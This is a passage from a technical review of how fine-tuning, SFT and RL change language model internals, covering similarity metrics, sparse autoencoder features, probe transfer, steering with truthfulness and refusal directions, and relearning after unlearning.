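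Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in function. Over six tests on language models, the average rank correlation was 0.580 for Procrustes distance and 0.557 for CKA, so neither is much better overall. One test especially relevant to fine-tuning used 100 BERT models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. Their accuracy on a set of unusual sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and differences in their activations on ordinary sentences correlated with differences in this accuracy at 0.551 for Procrustes and 0.462 for CKA. But when the models also differed in their pretraining seeds, the correlations on two other sets of unusual sentences stayed below 0.25 for every metric. Similarity scores can therefore give some hint of off-distribution behaviour, but they can't replace testing it.

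CKA can also greatly understate similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which MohammadReza Davari and colleagues took two identical representations and moved one input's activations far from the rest in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. That one input accounts for most of the variance, so it largely determines the score. Procrustes distance has much the same problem, because the input also dominates its normalisation. Davari and colleagues also altered several layers of a network so that the CKA between them took values chosen in advance, while barely changing the network's behaviour.

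This can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the score. Many language models produce unusually large activations at the first token, and a small change there could outweigh everything else. Recalculating both metrics without the few largest rows shows whether those rows determine the result.

### Why the late layers seem to change most

Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers. They measured the similarities between tokens within each model, then correlated the two models' results, a method related to CKA. After they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with the base model's. Fine-tuning on reading comprehension changed little up to layer 7. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words) changed the network from layer 4 or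 5 onwards.

Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. On the sentence task, accuracy hardly fell until they froze the last two layers as well. This shows that changing the late layers is enough to learn the task, but early changes may still have an effect when training allows them. They described fine-tuning as a conservative process, but also suggested that layers near the output may change most simply because they receive the largest updates. Training computes gradients from the output backwards, and the gradients tend to shrink on the way.

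Billa tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most were transformers, the standard design for language models, but one was a recurrent network and one was a state-space model. Some runs continued the original pretraining task or a close variant. Others used contrastive objectives, which make the activations for two versions of the same text more alike and those for different texts less alike. None involved instruction tuning or RL. For each run, Billa measured the Procrustes distance at the seven depths and fitted a straight line. In 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training, the line sloped upwards, so change tended to grow towards the output. The line also sloped upwards in all 12 ordinary runs on the six larger models.

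The fitted slope can be positive even when the distance doesn't rise steadily with depth. When Billa trained the small open model Pythia-160m on one contrastive objective, the distance was 0.13 at the first depth, about 1.17 through the middle of the network and 0.57 at the final layer. The slope was still clearly positive, at 0.42, although the middle changed about twice as much as the end. Some of the training recipes were also designed to change the late layers more. One reduced the learning rate by 5% for each layer further from the output, and another froze the lower half of the network. These recipes can't fully explain the positive slope, because it also appeared when all layers had the same learning rate.

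To test whether late layers changed more only because their weights moved more, Billa rescaled each layer's weight change after every training step so that ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ was always 0.001, keeping its direction the same. If weight movement were the only cause, the slope should have disappeared. Billa ran this equal-step control on five small transformers with four objectives each. Twelve of the 20 slopes stayed clearly positive, one was close to zero at 0.018, and the other seven were zero or negative. Two further runs tested larger models.

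| Model | Training objective | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | Next word | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | Contrastive (SimCSE) | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | Next word | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Next word | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | Next word | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Next word | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The results varied with the design of the layers. A transformer layer has two main parts. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, the second part works on the output of the first, and 10 of 12 slopes survived. In Pythia and CodeGen, both parts read the same input and the layer adds their outputs together, and only two of eight slopes clearly survived. But Pythia-1.4B kept a steeper slope than OPT-1.3B, although OPT had the steeper slope among the small models. Billa concludes that the tendency has several causes, whose importance depends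 on the model's design, its size and the training objective.

Even the remaining slopes are hard to interpret. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so an early change carries forward and can add to later ones. Activations may therefore differ more near the output even if every layer's weights have moved equally far. Equal steps don't guarantee equal total movement, because successive steps may cancel more in some layers than in others. The control also changed the models much more than ordinary training did. In Pythia-160m trained on next words, the distance 40% of the way through the network was 0.088 after ordinary training and 0.956 with the control. Part of the slope may have been lost because the whole network moved so far.

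### Reading "only the late layers changed"

Finding that only the late layers changed is weak evidence of a shallow change, because ordinary training tends to produce this pattern anyway. A steep slope also does not indicate a mild change. In eight of nine models, Billa found that slopes tended to be steeper for objectives less like the original pretraining, as judged by their gradients before fine-tuning. The layers that change most also may not be the ones that matter most to the new behaviour.

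An unchanged early layer is more informative. Suppose the activations at layer 6 on French text differ no more between the base and fine-tuned models than between two fine-tuning reruns, and the unrotated difference and the column means give the same result. Then layer 6 probably still computes most of what it did for French, although the metrics could miss the loss of a low-variance feature. This is evidence that the change is mostly elsewhere and against erasure at layer 6, but it doesn't show that later layers can still use layer 6's output.

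*Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* raises a more basic objection to these comparisons, arguing that researchers should not interpret similarity scores directly or compare them between layers. The variance example shows why. Deleting the forty small features gives a CKA of 0.998 if the large feature has variance 100, but 0.85 if it has variance 10. The same loss would look nearly 80 times larger, as measured by 1 − CKA, in a layer with the lower variance.

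Something similar may affect another of Billa's results. By CKA, the final layer of OPT-125m accounted for essentially 100% of the change across the seven depths. But in the ordinary next-word run, it accounted for only 56% of the summed Procrustes distances. Squaring the distances before summing them raises its share to 87%, which is a fairer comparison because 1 − CKA also grows with the square of a small change. The late layers still changed most, but the earlier layers changed too.

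*Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* proposes comparing each score with scores from controlled versions of the same problem, whose datasets range from the original to a fully random one. For a fine-tuned language model, the distance between reruns at the same layer can serve as the unit. Reporting that layer 6 moved 1.1 times that distance and layer 20 moved five times, for example, would be more informative than reporting the raw numbers. A model that never had the ability can provide the other end of the scale.

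Model stitching tests function more directly. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connection, and measures how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA on image classifiers. It reports that CKA values are harder to interpret and that a variant of CKA can differ significantly from the functional similarity that stitching measures.

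### Large gains with little measured change

RL can greatly improve a model's test scores while barely changing its representations, as measured by CKA. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) studied models that went through mid-training, a phase of further training on about 27 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and then RL. In the three models compared, CKA between the versions before and after RL stayed above 0.998 on all three kinds of input. Yet when the mid-training data included science, RL raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, by 17 to 28 points.

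Runwal and colleagues also report a larger gain, with the average score on six reasoning benchmarks rising from below 12 to between 29 and 42. This gain combines the effects of mid-training and RL, so it shouldn't be compared with the 0.998, which describes RL alone. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights and RL changed about 5%, though rounding can make RL updates look sparser than they are.

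One explanation is that RL made small adjustments to abilities the model already had. Small adjustments can have large effects on a long answer. Suppose a solution takes 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 99% to 99.5%, the success rate rises from 13% to 37%. Runwal and colleagues found that RL was much less effective on most models without mid-training. These models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, stayed near zero. This fits the idea that RL depends on abilities from earlier training.

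But CKA was also 0.998 after forty features with 29% of the variance were deleted. RL could have changed many low-variance features that matter to the answers while barely changing the CKA score. Procrustes distances for the same models, or a repeat of the CKA calculation without the highest-variance directions, would help to distinguish these explanations. For now, the result supports the claim that RL preserved the broad arrangement of the activations, but it doesn't establish that RL left the underlying abilities unchanged.

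### Comparing sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can reveal changes that may be hard to see in raw activations. It is a small separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as refusals or programming syntax. An encoder computes each feature's strength and sets it to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold. A decoder adds up the remaining features, weighted by their strengths, to reconstruct the original activations.

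Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied this method to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school-level maths, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra used 2,000 examples for each of the first three tasks and 50 for the fourth. Google had trained the autoencoders on the model before this fine-tuning, and Chopra kept them fixed. The largest had 262,144 features for a layer with 1,152 activations.

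Chopra then calculated the cosine between the two models' activations at each token, and the cosine between their lists of feature strengths. For the sentence task, the results at three of the model's 26 layers were:

| Layer | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of sparse features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The other tasks showed the same pattern, with smaller drops. Chopra concludes that the underlying features changed substantially, even though the raw activations appeared stable.

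The two columns are not on a common scale, however. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are still separated by 28% of their length. The activations were also not centred, so if all inputs share a large common component, even activations for unrelated texts can have a high cosine. A cosine of 0.96 may therefore represent a considerable change.

The thresholds may exaggerate the change in the other column, since a tiny shift in the activations can switch off a feature just above its threshold and remove its whole strength from the list. The dictionary also comes from the model before fine-tuning, so it may describe the new activations badly or lack features for what the model has learned. Shifting the original activations by random vectors of the same length as the real change would provide a baseline. If the feature similarity also fell to 0.557 after these random shifts, the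 drop would not indicate anything specific to fine-tuning.

Chopra also reports that safety fine-tuning is unusual in affecting early layers most, with 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But these totals come from taking the top ten features for each selected direction of change, so they reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity scores don't show a stronger early effect either. Feature similarity at layer 7 was 0.898 after safety training, higher than after training on the sentence task (0.874) or maths (0.894).

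## Testing whether old probes still work

CKA and Procrustes distance compare everything a layer computes, so they can miss the loss of one important feature. A probe is a classifier that predicts a single property, such as the topic of a French sentence, from the activations at one layer. If a probe fitted on the base model still works on the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model probably still represents the property in the same way.

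### Transferred and retrained probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether English-only fine-tuning left information about French topics in place. The researcher takes a few hundred French sentences labelled "sport" or "politics", runs them through the base model and records the activations x at one layer. Fitting a linear probe means choosing weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

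is positive for sport and negative for politics. The researcher then runs a separate set of labelled sentences through the fine-tuned model and scores them with the same w and b. This is the transferred probe. The retrained probe has the same design and learns from the same sentences, but the researcher fits it to the fine-tuned model's activations.

Researchers often score probes by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. For a probe that separates sport sentences from politics sentences, AUC is the probability that a random sport sentence scores higher than a random politics sentence, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, some politics sentences may now pass the old cutoff for sport, but the AUC stays the same.

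| Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Works | The information is still there, in roughly its old form |
| Fails | Works | The information is still linearly readable, but in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe cannot read the information at this layer and position |

Real results usually fall between these cases, so the sizes of the gaps matter. The gap between the transferred and retrained probes shows how much the form of the information changed. The gap between the retrained probe and the original probe on the base model shows how much harder or easier the information became to read. If the transferred probe clearly beats the retrained one, the retrained probe was probably fitted badly, because it could have used the same weights.

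If both probes fail, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't separate, or at another layer or word. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) shows how much the form can matter. In the last layer of a very small BERT model, separating words by part of speech took 3,936 clusters, far more than there are parts of speech, yet a probe with two hidden layers was 90.8% accurate. After fine-tuning on the task, the arrangement was much simpler and 20 clusters were enough, but the same type of probe's accuracy rose only to 91.7%.

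### A rotated direction that the old probe still reads

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for harmful requests on four base models. Each had two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by SFT on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a computer process and how to kill a person, and held out a whole group of related prompts for each test.

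The table gives each probe's AUC and the angle by which the "safety direction" turned. The safety direction points from the average activations for safe prompts to the average activations for unsafe prompts.

| Base model | Original probe | Successor | Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
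| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The retrained probe was better in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so the old probe missed a little of the information available in the successor models. The samples are small, and the margins of error allow a loss of up to about 0.045 in one distilled model. Tsatsos notes that these margins are too narrow because the test rounds shared most of their training prompts. The result is stronger evidence against a large loss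 than for no loss.

A rotation of 35° sounds large, but its expected effect on AUC is modest. Suppose the two classes form round clouds of equal size, with bell-shaped distributions. Their separation along the probe's direction, in units of the spread within each class, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the safety direction turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the distance between the clouds along the probe's direction shrinks by cos θ, while their spread stays the same:

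d′ of the transferred probe = cos θ · d′ of the retrained probe

For the distilled Llama model, cos 35.1° is 0.82. Given the retrained probe's AUC of 0.930, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.886 for the transferred probe. The measured value was 0.897.

Across the four distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the predicted 82% to 86%. One possible reason is that the old probe's score depends only on movement along w. Suppose the class averages are 3 units apart along w, and fine-tuning adds a difference of 1.7 units at right angles to it. The safety direction then turns by about 30°, but the old probe's scores don't change. A retrained probe could use the added difference, but it gains little if activations within each class also vary widely in that direction. Tsatsos found the data consistent with an explanation of this kind but did not test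 it directly. The excess over the prediction was also inconsistent in the instruction-tuned models, so it may not be general.

The angle predicted poorly whether the probe would work. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since distillation turned 38 other directions by similar amounts. Tsatsos built these from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Models trained only by RL provided little evidence about the probe's robustness, because their activations had barely changed, with a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's.

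Probes can also fail to transfer. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for true and false statements on chat models, then fine-tuned the models on invented documents designed to change their beliefs. The probes' AUC for separating real entities from fictional and made-up ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B but only to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

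The probe may still measure the same property despite this fall. The Qwen models had also started to treat fiction as real, giving the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of existing, up from 3%. A probe that accurately tracked this belief would score worse against the facts. If fine-tuning may have changed the property itself, the researcher has to compare the probe's output with the model's new behaviour as well as with the original labels.

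### Truthfulness and refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a truthfulness probe whose weights were the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They fitted it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of the probe transferred from the base model was between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of a probe retrained on the tuned model. Results for an SFT version and for a Mistral model were similar.

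Du and colleagues also used the truthfulness direction for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs and measuring how the output changes. The base model's direction switched the fine-tuned models' answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as their own directions did. A classifier alone could not have shown that the base model's direction still had this effect after fine-tuning.

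For refusal, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful requests. Removing this direction should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
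| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |

The base model's refusal direction mostly failed to steer the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. But removing it from the Qwen model cut refusals from 85% to 13%, and adding it to the Llama SFT model produced many refusals. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to fine-tuned models. This fits most of these results, but it doesn't hold for every model or for both adding and removing the direction.

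Truthfulness clearly transferred better than refusal in the steering tests. The classification results can't support the same comparison, because Du and colleagues did not test whether the base refusal direction could still classify requests. The Llama base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, so there was little refusal behaviour from which to extract a direction. Du and colleagues chose the most effective token position separately for each model, so the Llama base and instruction-tuned directions came from different points in the prompt. Some of the difference between the two directions may be due to this difference in position.

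Tsatsos found that a probe trained to detect harmful requests in a base Llama model kept its AUC after instruction tuning. This may help explain the refusal result, which came from the same model family. The fine-tuned model may still represent harmfulness much as the base model did, but its refusals may depend on a different direction. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two studies used different prompts and token positions.

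### Reading the text and forming the answer

Activations at the words of a text mainly represent that text, whereas activations at the end of the prompt lead directly to the answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probe transfer at these two positions in six base models and their post-trained versions. The models read German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and had to answer whether a human or an AI had written each one.

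Laubrock measured both probes and answers with d′, where zero means guessing and a negative value means the order is backwards. Two-thirds of the way through the network, the median probe scored 1.35 on chats, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' answers often scored near or below zero, and post-training lowered their scores by another 0.34 on average. The models therefore contained information about authorship that their answers did not reflect.

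At positions in the text, moving a probe between the base and post-trained models reduced its performance by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, the drop grew towards the output and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Retrained probes still worked there, though in four of the six families they did worse than on the base model for at least one kind of text. So the information at the last position had mostly changed form, and some had become harder to read.

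The small loss at the text positions may understate the real loss, because 89% of the probe results for the textbook summaries and 67% for the newspaper segments were already at the highest d′ the test could measure. A probe at that ceiling can lose some of its separation without its score falling. The chats are more informative because their probes were below the ceiling, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16.

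These results suggest that post-training changed the readout, the steps that turn represented information into an answer. Laubrock tested this more directly by copying activations between versions of a model while they processed the same prompt. On the textbook summaries, the answers of Apertus, an open model, had a d′ of 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after. Copying the base model's activations for the text into layer 16 of the SFT model gave a d′ of −0.11. Copying its activations for the question and answer cue that followed the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost matching the base model.

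But SFT does not always change only the readout. In the lower layers of Apertus, copying the activations for the text reproduced part of the effect. Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as a sentence that a city is *not* in a certain country. SFT improved OLMo 2's answers. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 reproduced 82% of the improvement, so SFT had changed how the model represented the statement itself.

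The readout can also change before the last layers. When Laubrock joined the first eight layers of the Apertus SFT model to the last 24 layers of the base model, the combined model lost the base model's ability to judge textbook summaries. It scored −0.50, worse than either original model, so joining them may have caused some of the loss. Still, early weights can affect how the model later uses the text, even if probes on the text itself transfer well.

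The size of the transfer loss is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changed. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations, and some runs added about 2,000 examples of authorship judgments on news. The results below are for the newspaper segments.

| Extra training examples | d′ of the answers | Transfer loss at the answer position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 2.09 |
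| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.86 |

Training on random labels considerably changed the activations at the answer position without improving the answers. At the text positions, the transfer loss was almost never above 0.02, whichever labels the model was trained on.

### Controls for the probe

A probe may work because the prompt's wording reveals the label. The simplest check is a text-only classifier, which uses word or character counts instead of activations. On XSTest, the best one Tsatsos tried had an AUC of 0.728, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.03.

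In the authorship study, word frequencies did as well as the probes or better. For the chats, word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73, compared with 1.48 for a probe on the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, and 1.35 for the median probe deeper in the network. The probes' successful transfer therefore shows that the model still represents information available from the wording in the same way, but not that it ever had, or kept, a more abstract concept of AI authorship.

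Testing a probe on a different dataset can reveal what it has learned. A probe that Laubrock fitted on newspaper segments put the chat messages in the wrong order, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. A truth probe fitted on simple statements about cities got negated statements backwards in two base models. It apparently measured whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". Such a probe could transfer perfectly between models while measuring something other than its label.

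Tsatsos also tested the transferred probes on OR-Bench, where the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. But false positives rose at the old threshold. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. If a probe is going to block requests, its threshold needs to be checked again after fine-tuning, even if the AUC is stable.

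Tsatsos chose layers using only the training prompts, to avoid picking a favourable layer by luck. Repeating the test with one fixed layer per family gave changes of −0.019 to +0.027. A simpler probe, tried at every layer, lost at most 0.030. For a fine-tuning study, it is best to choose the layer on the base model and also report the full range. The study also needs to report results for the text and answer positions separately, because averaging them could hide the difference Laubrock found.

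A probe's design can also affect how well it transfers. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that one kind of probe kept an AUC of about 0.75 when moved from an early pretraining checkpoint to the final one, while the AUC of another kind, based on LoRA, fell from 0.67 to 0.56. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because it fitted the details of one checkpoint too closely.

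A probe can also learn the task, working out the answer from simpler information in the activations. For example, a model that never learned French may still have different activations for "football" and "élection", and a retrained probe could learn which French words go with which topic. Researchers should therefore fit the same probe on the never-French model, and count only a score above that baseline as evidence that French survived. Laubrock also shuffled the labels and got an AUC of 0.50, which shows that the probes had not just memorised their training texts, but doesn't show that the model had already worked out the answer.

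This problem affects the retrained probe more, because the transferred probe's weights are fixed and it can't learn anything from the fine-tuned model. If the transferred probe works, the activations must still vary with the label as they did before, although the probe may have learned the wrong property originally.

### Information the model does not use

A probe can use any pattern in the activations, but the model's output depends only on the patterns its later layers use. Suppose one activation in a layer tracks the topic of a French sentence, and every weight the later layers apply to it is zero. A probe could read the topic perfectly, yet changing the activation would have no effect on the output. This is one reason probes can stay accurate after fine-tuning has suppressed a behaviour.

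In Apertus before SFT, a probe at the last position of the prompt perfectly separated true from false negated statements, but the model's answers ranked them backwards, with a d′ of −0.88. After SFT, the answers were nearly perfect, with a d′ at the test's ceiling of 4.54. Comparing retrained probes would have shown no change, because the statements were already perfectly separable before SFT.

To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output, as in the steering and copying experiments. Du and colleagues did this for truthfulness, which gives stronger evidence that the model still uses the old direction than a transferred probe alone. Steering can still mislead, because an added direction can affect the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Laubrock therefore compared steering along the truth direction with steering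 along 100 control directions. In the two SFT models, the truth direction moved the answers more than the controls did, but in their base versions its effect was indistinguishable from that of the controls.

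## Measuring how fast a removed ability returns

A probe may find French in a model that never writes it, but it can't show how easily the model would start writing it again. Relearning tests this directly. The researcher trains the fine-tuned model on the lost ability, counts the steps until it reaches a chosen score, and does the same with a model that never had the ability. The savings score compares the two:

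savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps for a model that never had the ability)

If the English-only model relearns French in 40 steps and a model pretrained without French needs 400 to learn it, the savings score is 1 − 40/400 = 0.9. A score of 0 means the earlier French training gave no advantage, and a negative score means relearning was slower than learning for the first time. The speech models of Plantinga and colleagues, which relearned their first language in about 14% fewer steps, score about 0.14.

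Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a step count alone is not enough to tell whether a method hid the information or removed it.

### Choices that decide the score

Jain and colleagues' results show how much the threshold matters. They pretrained small models on simple English stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one of the fine-tuning recipes.

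| Steps of training on twists | Model that had lost twists | Model that never had them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

With a threshold of 40%, the first model needs 30 steps and the control needs 300, so the savings score is 0.9. With a threshold of 75%, both models first pass it at 3,000 steps, so the score is 0. The measurements are widely spaced and the true crossing points lie somewhere between them, but the score clearly depends on the threshold. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each sample has only about 16 stories and a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points.

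A model trained with another recipe still put twists in 44% of its stories before relearning began. Such a model passes a low threshold immediately because it never fully lost the ability, so savings scores are easiest to interpret when both models start at the same level.

An alternative that needs no threshold is the relearning convergence delay, which Tran and Woo (2026) propose in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. It adds up the remaining error over K steps of relearning:

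delay = Σ (error after t steps − error of a fully trained model), for t = 0 to K

A model that recovers most of its ability quickly but takes a long time to regain the last few points has a small delay, whereas measuring the time to reach a high threshold would make it look slow. To get a savings score for the whole curve, one could divide the delay by that of a model that never had the ability and subtract the result from 1. This score would still depend on K and on where each model starts.

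The training budget matters most when a model doesn't reach the threshold. If the fine-tuned model relearns in 40 steps and the control is still short of the threshold when training stops at 200, the savings score is more than 0.8, but its exact value is unknown. Unequal budgets can also create false differences. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark that had compared relearning texts after one pass through each, which gave larger sets more training steps. Text on the same topic as the forgotten material had seemed to work best, but most of that advantage disappeared when the study gave each text the same number of steps and took the best score at any step. Taking the best of many noisy scores raises the result, so the control should be scored the same way.

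A learning rate that is too low makes any ability look lost, and one that is too high can damage the model during relearning. The best rate may also differ between the two models. The safest approach is to try several rates on both and compare each model's best result. Deeb and Roger tried six, from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032.

### Reviving a wrapped ability

The savings score can be used to test the claim of Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a wrapper and leaves the underlying ability intact. They studied two artificial settings. In one, they used Tracr, a tool that converts a program into the weights of a transformer, so they knew exactly what the model computed. In the other, they trained a small language model on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. Each string began with markers that named a task and a letter, such as counting the a's.

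In the main experiment, pretraining taught the model mostly to count a's, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning taught it to count b's. On some of the fine-tuning data, the model could use a shortcut and add one to the count of a's. Jain and colleagues call an ability "weakly relevant" if it gives the right answers only through such a shortcut, and "strongly relevant" if it also works on data where the shortcut fails. They varied the relevance by setting the share of pretraining counting examples that required counting b's between 0.1% and 30%.

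They looked for wrappers in the models that had rarely counted b's. After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the ability to count a's and made the model worse at the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the middle layers. At ten times that learning rate, the probes did worse on these models, so fine-tuning had changed more than a few neurons. In the Tracr models, the model still attended to the a's after fine-tuning at the lower rate.

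When trained to count a's again, the fine-tuned models with a strongly relevant ability took 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. A control pretrained to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's perfectly, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Taken at face value, these figures give savings of 0.78 to 0.98 for the strongly relevant ability but only 0.33 for the weakly relevant one.

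The pruning evidence for a wrapper therefore comes from the kind of model that relearned most slowly. Searching for the right neurons to remove can restore an ability more directly than ordinary training does, so a model can have a low savings score even when a small wrapper covers an intact ability.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities. Their evidence supports this for small models, simple tasks and low learning rates. The artificial tasks may make wrappers unusually easy to learn, because a marker at the start of every string identifies which ability to redirect. The experiment with stories is more realistic. Models that had stopped producing twists regained them faster than the control at first, but the samples are too small to add much evidence.

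### When relearning fails

Unlearning methods are fine-tuning methods designed to remove particular knowledge, so they are a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify their effects by two drops in score. Here E is the score on a set of test material, θ₀ the original model, θᵤ the model after unlearning and θᵣ the model after relearning:

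Δᵤ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵤ)

Δᵣ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵣ)

The forget set is the material the method should remove, and the retain set is the material the model should keep. Forgetting is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on both sets, and non-catastrophic if Δᵤ is near zero on the retain set. It is reversible if Δᵣ on the forget set is near zero, and irreversible if Δᵣ remains large. These two distinctions give four regimes, and the table shows an example of each from Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights that was trained to forget research abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set worse, UnDIAL trains it to copy an adjusted version of its own outputs, and WAGLE restricts the changes to influential weights.

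| Regime | Method and learning rate | Forget set: original, unlearned, relearned | Retain set: original, unlearned, relearned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 78.9%, 16.8%, 80.8% | 65.5%, 14.4%, 65.2% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | UnDIAL, 0.000003 | 78.9%, 46.5%, 79.5% | 65.5%, 59.4%, 65.1% |
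| Apparently irreversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient ascent with WAGLE, 0.00002 | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |

Xu and colleagues don't set numerical thresholds for "large" and "near zero", and some cases are hard to classify. They call one run reversible and non-catastrophic. It used negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent. But its forget-set accuracy was 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after relearning, so relearning recovered nothing. The run fits their description only if a remaining loss of almost eight points counts as near zero.

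The second row of the table is also poor evidence of erasure. The model lost the retain set as completely as the forget set, which suggests general damage. The learning rate for relearning may also have been too high. In shorter runs at the same listed rate, one model's accuracy on the forget set fell from 77.0% to 61.6% while it was relearning that set. Another model's score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 24.7% to 2.0%. If relearning used the same high rate as unlearning, as the layout of the results suggests, a lower rate might have recovered more than 2.1%.

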